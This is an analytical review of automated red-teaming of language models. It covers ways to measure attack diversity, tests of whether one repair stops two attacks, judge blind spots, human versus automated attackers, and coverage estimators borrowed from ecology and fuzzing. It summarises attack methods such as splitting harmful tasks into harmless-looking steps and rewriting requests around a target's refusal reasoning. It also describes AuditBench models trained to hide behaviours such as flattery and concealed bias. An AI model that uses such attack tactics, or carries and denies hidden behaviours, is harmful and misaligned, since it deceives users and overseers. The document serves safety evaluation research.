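Counting failed attempts can make an attacker look more inventive than it is. For example, the novelty-rewarded attacker that Lee and colleagues tried against Llama 2 wrote very varied prompts, but all of them failed. Variety among attempts is still worth measuring because it indicates how widely the attacker is searching, but only variety among successes shows how different the weaknesses it found are.

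Measuring only successful attacks can leave very few to compare. In Tava's three earlier runs, the number of behaviours with at least two successful attacks ranged from 5 to 92 out of 96, depending on the update. An average taken early in a run can therefore cover quite different behaviours from one taken late. Comparing only the behaviours that appear in both, with the same number of successes drawn from each, would largely remove this problem.

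Attackers also need to be compared at equal budgets, especially when the measure is a count. Suppose each of an attacker's successes is equally likely to be any of 20 kinds of attack. It will have found about 13 kinds on average after 20 successes and nearly all 20 after 100, even though its behavior hasn't changed. The number of filled cells likewise grows with the number of attempts. Self-BLEU, by contrast, makes larger sets look less diverse, because each added prompt gives the others more wording to match.

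An attacker that has learned less will often look more varied, even when budgets are equal. Tava therefore also compared the three versions of the experiment at similar success rates.

| Version | Success, iteration 12 | ADR, iteration 12 | ADR at 40–50% success | ADR at 50–60% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models trained | 50% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Frozen defender | 61% | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
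| Half learning rate | 16% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

At iteration 12, halving the learning rate seems to have preserved all of the original variety. At equal success, however, it preserved less variety than the normal learning rate did. Most of its apparent advantage came from having learned less by iteration 12. Each matched average covers only one to four checkpoints from a single run, so the exact gaps mean little, but the change in ranking is a good reason to compare methods at equal success before concluding that one produces more diverse attacks.

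### Agreement with people

Research on text in general gives some guidance on which measure to trust. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 embedding measures could correctly rank sets of 10,000 items by diversity. The sets were built to differ in the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over the topics, and how far apart the topics were.

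Average pairwise distance did fairly well on simulated data, but its correlation with the correct order fell by about half on Wikipedia sentences, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. On the Wikipedia sentences, the Vendi score had an average correlation of 0.77 across the three kinds of change. The best measure, Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, averaged 0.88. No measure was reliable on all three kinds of change. The results also depended on the encoder, and average distance did noticeably better with one of the alternatives.

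How varied a set of texts appears can depend entirely on the encoder used to measure the distances between them. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an encoder for meaning, the average distances were practically equal, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an encoder for style, they were 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. A red team has a harder problem, because a tactic is not quite meaning or style. Wang, Xue and colleagues point out that rewarding embedding distance in training need not produce varied attack styles or risk categories.

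Word-based measures seem to approach their maximum when responses are only moderately diverse. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a language model rated the diversity of sets of ten responses on a five-level scale. The word-based scores were near their maximum once the rating reached 2 or 3, while embedding distance kept rising across all five levels. Tava's three-word distance fits this pattern, since it was close to its maximum from the start.

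Ratings by people would be a better standard, but people often confuse variety with quality. This is partly why *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) uses a language model for its ratings. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that the same confusion may have affected its results. Three people rated each set of five stories, and a method that scored well on the automatic measure did relatively worse with them, possibly because its individual stories were poor. Even so, a diversity score designed for stories matched people's ranking of the methods more closely than cosine distance did.

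Embeddings are still a reasonable starting point. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tests a new diversity measure, based on how predictable each text becomes given the others, on datasets with human-grounded diversity labels. An older measure based on sentence embeddings separated varied sets from repetitive ones more accurately. In *PLDiv* (2026), agreement between automatic measures and human scores depended on the task, though story completion was the main exception to otherwise consistent results.

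These studies are good evidence that wording is a weak guide to real differences and that average distance can mislead. But none of them used attacks, so they can't establish which measure best separates one tactic from another.

### Does one repair stop both attacks?

Two attacks may look different and still exploit the same weakness. A more direct test is to repair the target against one set of attacks and see whether the other set still works.

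Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Active Attacks* to compare two attackers. The baseline was a GFlowNet like Lee and colleagues'. The new system trained the same kind of attacker but regularly taught the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then reset the attacker and its memory. Because the earlier attacks no longer worked, the attacker had to look for different ones.

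Targets trained on the baseline's attacks still gave harmful answers to 31.28% of the new system's attacks, while targets trained on the new system's attacks did so for only 0.07% of the baseline's. The new system apparently covered nearly everything the baseline found, and much more, with 6% more computation. Yun and colleagues present the result as a ratio of more than 400, but the gap of 31 percentage points is more informative because a ratio with a denominator so close to zero is unstable. In their examples, three of the baseline's attacks reword a single request for private information, which fits the result.

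Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-RT*, built a similar test into their diversity score. They defended each target against the strategies from a first round, let each method attack again, and measured its success. They also reported the average similarity between strategies, so the two measures can be compared. The table shows the results for Vicuna 7B, an open chat model from 2023. Its last column is calculated from the two before it.

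| Method | Similarity of strategies | Success before defence | Success after defence | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating past successes | 0.86 | 36.9% | 5.2% | 14% |
| Few-shot prompting | 0.70 | 29.6% | 6.3% | 21% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.64 | 32.0% | 20.1% | 63% |
| Auto-RT | 0.57 | 56.4% | 46.8% | 83% |

The two measures rank the methods in the same order, which gives some support for using embeddings, but they disagree widely about how much the methods differ. Few-shot prompting and reinforcement learning were only 0.06 apart in similarity, yet one lost most of its success after the defence and the other kept most of it. Some of that difference in success may reflect how well each method finds new attacks in the second round, rather than how varied its first-round attacks were.

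The repair can also distort the result. If the target learns to refuse almost everything, it will resist both sets of attacks, and two separate weaknesses will look like one. A tester can check for this by seeing whether the target still answers harmless requests. If the target learns only to recognise particular phrases, rewordings of one attack will look like separate weaknesses. Testing the repaired target on fresh paraphrases of the attacks it was trained on would help to rule that out.

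### Failures the judge does not flag

All these comparisons depend on the judge. Suppose ten attacks get past a target's safeguards, four by drawing out help with fraud and six by drawing out private data, but the judge recognises only fraud. The record will show four successes and six failures. Any measure of variety among successes will leave out the privacy attacks, and a measure over all attempts will include their text but not show that they worked. Because the error is in the judge's labels, a better formula or encoder can't correct it.

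Zhao and colleagues replaced the safety classifier in their training loop with Llama Guard 2, which covers more topics. Their method, DiveR-CT, then found attacks related to cybersecurity that had not appeared in the main experiments. Plain reinforcement learning and the curiosity reward did not find them even with the new classifier, so finding them required both a classifier that could detect the failure and an attacker that explored enough to reach it.

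A second judge can find some of the failures the first one missed if the loop has kept its failed attempts and the target's replies. Perez and colleagues similarly found leaked training text in replies they had already checked for offensive language. But a second judge can score only the attacks that the loop wrote. If the first judge didn't reward privacy failures, nothing steered the attacker toward them, and even a complete log may contain very few.

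## Do these loops miss whole categories of failure?

An attacker that has narrowed to one tactic may already have found every kind of failure its target has, while a varied attacker may miss one entirely. The trained attackers that narrowed to a few families therefore don't show whether these loops miss whole categories of failure, and neither does the defender that trained on narrow attacks and stayed weak against persona prompts.

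### The test that would settle it

A direct test needs a target whose failures the testers know in advance. They could train a model to misbehave in 20 different ways and confirm that a suitable prompt triggers each one. They would then run five versions of the same attacker: one with a queue, one with a ranking, one with a grid, one with a novelty reward and one with no memory. Every version would get the same seeds, the same number of queries and a judge that can recognise all 20 failures. The testers would compare how many of the planted failures each version finds, averaged over several runs.

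If the version without memory finds 14 of the 20 categories and the ranking finds 8, the ranking has made the tester miss six more categories, however many successes it recorded. If both versions keep missing the same six, memory isn't the reason. The tester needs several runs because a run can also miss a category by chance. If a single run has a 61% chance of missing a failure, five independent runs have only an 8% chance of all missing it.

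No one seems to have published this comparison. The closest study is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit to it. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what was hidden. The agent wrote the same amount of text with every set of tools and had 16 runs per model with each.

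The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools rather than memory policies, but one of the tools works much like an archive. Petri, an automated auditing system, had already tested each model from 106 starting instructions, and the archive kept the 50 conversations scored as most concerning or bizarre. The agent could read these before and during its own investigation.

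| Planted behaviour | Chat only | Chat and stored conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 35.5% of runs | 30.9% of runs |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

The overall rate changed little, but the agent found different things. Runs that read the summaries probed the target about a third as often as runs without the archive, and half of them used those probes to check ideas from the archive. A store of past findings can therefore lead an agent away from a failure it would otherwise have found almost every time.

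Part of this effect must come from Petri's starting instructions, which focused on opportunities for sabotage. The agent was also reading another system's findings rather than its own. Because each model had only one planted behaviour, the study can't show whether finding one failure makes an attacker less likely to find the next.

Planting several behaviours in one model would fill that gap, though the results might depend on how the testers plant them. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone. A ranking of memory policies could also change with how the behaviours are planted.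 Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than problems that emerge more diffusely.

Security challenges are another kind of target with known answers. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 70 challenges that required breaking into AI systems. Frontier models solved 49% of the prompt-injection challenges on average, but even the best solved fewer than 26% of those that required exploiting the surrounding system or recovering information from inside a model. Today's models would probably do better, but the gap still shows that an attacker's success in one category is a poor guide to its success in another.

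Reports of "coverage" usually rely on a weaker test than whether an attacker finds known failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories an attacker activates. Even a score of six out of six can't show whether the attacker misses failures outside those categories.

Comparisons between whole systems have a different problem, because the systems can differ in more than their memory. *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker for models that take both images and text. Its memory has a slot for each combination of risk and strategy. The attacker ignores this memory in some attempts, but does so less often as the run goes on. Its attacks were almost twice as diverse as those of an earlier system, X-Teaming. But Chen and colleagues also added 11 new attack strategies,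 so the difference can't be attributed to the memory alone.

### People against automation

If automated attackers missed whole categories of failure, people should be able to find some of those failures. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) argued that automated methods with little variety leave possible attacks uninvestigated, but it did not measure how many. Two 2025 studies compared people with automation directly and reached opposite results.

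In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, most of which involved getting a language model to reveal a secret. They counted all of a user's attempts on one challenge as a single effort. Efforts that used any automation succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those that used none.

The automated group included people who switched between scripts and typing by hand. These mixed efforts made up 187 of the group's 347 efforts and succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. Automated sessions also averaged far more attempts than manual ones (472.5 versus 8.0).

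The results varied greatly between challenges. These seven show the range, under the platform's own names for them.

| Challenge | Users | Share using automation | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| popcorn | 26 | 85% | 0% | 50% |
| deeptweak | 33 | 48% | 0% | 56% |
| turtle | 87 | 5% | 8% | 75% |
| bear4 | 492 | 8% | 84% | 95% |
| extractor | 831 | 2% | 33% | 27% |
| librarian | 82 | 5% | 41% | 25% |
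| squeeze3 | 83 | 2% | 9% | 0% |

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, but blind spots depend more on whether anyone in a group succeeded at all. Users with automation solved 29 challenges between them, and users without it solved 28. Only about two users tried automation on squeeze3, the one challenge it never solved, so that failure is weak evidence of a blind spot.

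Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation does best on challenges that require systematic exploration or pattern matching, and that people sometimes do better on those that require creative reasoning. In their examples, a script extracted protected data from a database chatbot on its 614th attempt, while a person solved another challenge in 12 attempts by disguising the request as a game. But on one of the challenges they class as systematic exploration, manual solutions took 3.9 minutes and automated ones took 25.8.

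They also warn of selection bias. People who can solve a challenge in five minutes have no reason to write a script, so automation appears mostly on hard challenges. Users who can write a script may also be more skilled or more persistent, which would inflate automation's success rate. "Automation" here also includes brute force, so the results aren't specific to loops that learn from past attacks.

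In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested defences against prompt injection with a search much closer to the loops in earlier sections. A language model rewrote past attacks, and a MAP-Elites grid kept the best for each range of length and diversity. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the competition and the search covered, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

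Nasr and colleagues explain why this comparison is difficult. Participants range from experts to beginners, so an average participant is a poor standard. An attempt takes a person far more time than it takes a program. The 100% figure also pools up to several hundred people per scenario, while the search had one run of at most 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

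The search could therefore have failed in the other 31% of scenarios because of bad luck or a blind spot. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, two runs would succeed in 90% of scenarios and four runs in 99%. If the search could never have found an attack for the scenarios it missed, extra runs would add nothing. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to help significantly, because results varied a lot between runs. They also noticed that the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which is consistent with each run settling early on a few ideas.

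They also informally tried a single database as the archive, instead of a grid with several separate populations. The grid worked better in a few settings, but they don't believe the choice has a large effect on success. They did not report whether the two archives led to different kinds of attack.

A newer attacker, GPT-Red, has since outperformed people on a similar task. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, and it succeeded far more often than the human competitors had. They add that people may still find situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. Their experiment couldn't test this because they gave GPT-Red both the scenario and the goal.

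Two further results suggest that such a loop isn't confined to familiar ideas. During training, GPT-Red developed a class of attack that imitates the target's own reasoning. This class was new to Wallace and colleagues, and another group discovered it at about the same time. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model resisted every human-written attack from the same competition. Its training, including GPT-Red's attacks, apparently covered what those competitors had found. But the competitors had written their attacks for older models, and nobody in this test tried to find new attacks on GPT-5.6.

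### From 22% to over 90%

Changing the search method can expose a target that had looked safe. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, took part in tournaments where some teams defended AI coding assistants and others attacked them. In the second tournament, their attacker used a bandit, a rule that divides attempts among fixed options according to how well each has worked. The options were prompt categories the researchers had assembled by hand. One team's assistant gave in to only 22% of attacks seeking help with malicious software. In the third tournament, with a new attacker called ASTRA, the figure was over 90%.

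ASTRA divides possible requests along several dimensions, such as the type of bug and the type of coding task, and arranges each dimension as a tree from general to specific. When a request succeeds, the system raises its estimate for the whole branch and tests similar requests. This memory policy is broader than the bandit's because one result affects many related options.

However, the policy was only one of several changes between the tournaments:

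- The trees contained new kinds of request, including harmful tasks split into ordinary-looking steps and references to events after the target's training.
- When the target refused, ASTRA could ask for its reasoning and rewrite the request to exploit a weak step. In practice rounds, this raised success by 6% to 39%, depending on the defending team.
- A new, smaller judge model decided which attacks had succeeded.
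- The defending team had probably changed its assistant too. Xu and colleagues matched the teams between tournaments by the wording of their refusals.

The same defending team's results also varied by task. When the attackers tried to make its assistant write insecure code, their success rate fell by about 20% between the two tournaments. Xu and colleagues examined the results by hand and attributed the drop mainly to errors by the new judge.

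A simulation also compared the bandit's search rule with ASTRA's in isolation. Both chose among the same 30 types of prompt, with success rates taken from tournament data. ASTRA's rule found the weak types sooner, within 100 to 300 conversations. With a larger budget, both rules settled on the most vulnerable types and had similar success rates.

In this simulation, the better memory policy saved time but didn't find anything that the bandit would never have found. So much of the jump from 22% probably came from requests that the old attacker couldn't choose. However, the simulation measured average success, and a tester who wants to find every weak type would need to know how many of the 30 each rule found.

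### The same problem in vehicle testing

Engineers ran into a similar problem with adaptive stress testing, a way of finding failures in aircraft collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars. A search algorithm, often reinforcement learning, controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. The algorithm gets a higher reward for failures that are more likely to happen in reality, so it tends to produce the most likely type of crash repeatedly.

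One remedy is to reward crashes that unfold differently from earlier ones, much like a novelty reward. Another is to build knowledge of the road into the reward, for instance by giving less reward for crashes the car could not have avoided. Red teams can borrow both ideas, but deciding what counts as different is harder for them because a simulator records positions and speeds, and there is no equally natural way to measure the tactic behind a piece of text.

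### Estimating what a loop has not found

A tester can estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered from the number that have turned up only once or twice. If many kinds have appeared just once, others probably haven't appeared yet. Ecologists face the same question when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces one of the main methods for this estimate to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

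*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies these methods to the number of different meanings among a language model's answers. It gives the Good–Turing estimate of coverage as

*C* = 1 − *f*₁/*n*

Here *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Coverage is the share of future observations that will belong to a kind already seen.

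Suppose an attacker has 200 successes from 20 families, with six families seen once and three seen twice. Coverage is 1 − 6/200, or 97%, so the chance that the next success comes from a new family is about 3%. This is because each of the six successes from families seen once would have been new to a tester who had the other 199, and those six are 3% of the total.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of families. If *f*₂ is the number of families seen exactly twice, then

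total families ≥ families seen + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 20 + 36/6 = 26

To see where this comes from, let λ be the average number of times a family should appear in a sample of this size. If successes are independent, a rare family's count roughly follows a Poisson distribution. The expected numbers of families seen zero, one and two times are then

*f*₀ = Σ e^(−λ), *f*₁ = Σ λe^(−λ), *f*₂ = Σ λ²e^(−λ)/2

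where each sum covers all families. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives *f*₁² ≤ *f*₀ × 2*f*₂, so at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) families remain unseen. The result is a minimum because the two sides are equal only if all families are equally common. Very rare families can hide in any number without affecting the estimate much.

The two estimates are consistent. If the six unseen families together make up 3% of successes, each accounts for about 0.5%, and another 200 independent successes should reveal about four of them. Neither estimate measures how serious the missing failures are.

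Both formulas assume that every success is an independent draw from the same mix of families, but a loop with memory doesn't work that way. For example, it might take each of the six families it has found only once and successfully imitate that attack one more time.

| | Before | After six imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 200 | 206 |
| Families seen | 20 | 20 |
| Families seen once | 6 | 0 |
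| Families seen twice | 3 | 9 |
| Estimated chance of a new family | 3% | 0% |
| Estimated number of families | at least 26 | at least 20 |

The loop has not searched anywhere new, yet both estimates now indicate that it has found everything. Repeating a common family also distorts the estimated chance of finding a new one. If the loop adds 800 rewordings of its most common attack to the original 200 successes, that estimate falls from 3% to 0.6%.

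Software testers know this problem from fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. *STADS* (2018) proposed treating fuzzing as a search for species and reported good early results, even for a fuzzer that learns from its finds. This type, called a greybox fuzzer, stores any input that reaches a new part of the program and makes later inputs by slightly changing the stored ones. FLIRT and Rainbow Teaming work in much the same way.

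In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially understate the remaining risk for a greybox fuzzer. The fuzzer becomes more likely to reach a particular error as it collects better starting points, so its past results are a poor guide to what it can still find. An engineer who trusts the estimate may stop the run orders of magnitude too early. Böhme and colleagues developed new estimators that correct for this bias, but a red team would have to check that they suit attacks written by a language model.

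Very long runs can also miss bugs. The free service OSS-Fuzz continuously tests more than 1,300 open-source projects, and GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that some still contain serious vulnerabilities after years of enrollment.

A red team can get a more reliable estimate by running some of its attempts with the memory switched off. These attempts are independent, so the formulas apply. If 200 successes without memory contain six families that appear only once each, the 3% figure is reasonable for that attacker, and the tester can also check which of those families the main loop never found. The estimate still covers only families that this attacker sometimes writes and this judge recognises, because any others have no effect on *f*₁ or *f*₂.

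### Three causes of a miss

When a loop misses a category of failure, the memory policy is at fault only if the memory discarded the lead. Otherwise, either the attacker never proposed the right attack or the judge failed to recognise a success.

An automated attacker can discard a lead by dropping a weak early attack from its memory or by giving up on everything that resembles it. ASTRA is designed to do the second. If the target safely handles one request about deleting log files, ASTRA may stop testing the whole class of similar requests to save queries. This is efficient if similar requests have similar results, but if they don't, one unlucky test can hide a real weakness for the rest of the run.

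The attacker's own limits are harder to notice because they don't show up in the log. One behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues planted was giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. An agent limited to ordinary chat rarely discovered it, presumably because the agent had no reason to claim to work there. When the agent had a tool that made the target write users' messages, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. The users that the target invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea.

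How a system prompts a model for ideas can matter as much as which model it uses. When Xu and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter model to list safety problems with an email assistant, it produced about 30 different ones. They then had it name about 20 aspects of the task, such as privacy and business type, and list problems under each. This produced about 260 problems, and no rule for storing attacks could have recovered the other 230 or so from the original list.

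Agents can fail to recognise a behaviour even when they have clear evidence of it. Another of the planted behaviours made a model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The stored summaries described this directly, but the investigating agents mistook it for ordinary flattery. A judge that checks only for listed harms would be at least as likely to miss such a failure.

When a person finds a failure that the loop missed, a tester can work out the cause in a few steps:

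1. Give the successful attack and the target's reply to the loop's judge. If the judge doesn't flag them, the judge is at fault, whatever else went wrong.
2. If it does flag them, search the log for similar attempts. A promising attempt that the loop never followed up points to the memory. Restarting from that attempt under a different memory policy would confirm it.
3. If the log has nothing similar, run the attacker several times without memory on the same budget. If it now finds the failure, the memory was probably steering it elsewhere.
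4. If it still doesn't, describe the failure to the attacker and ask for an attack. An attacker that succeeds only after this hint lacked the idea, and one that still fails probably lacks the skill.
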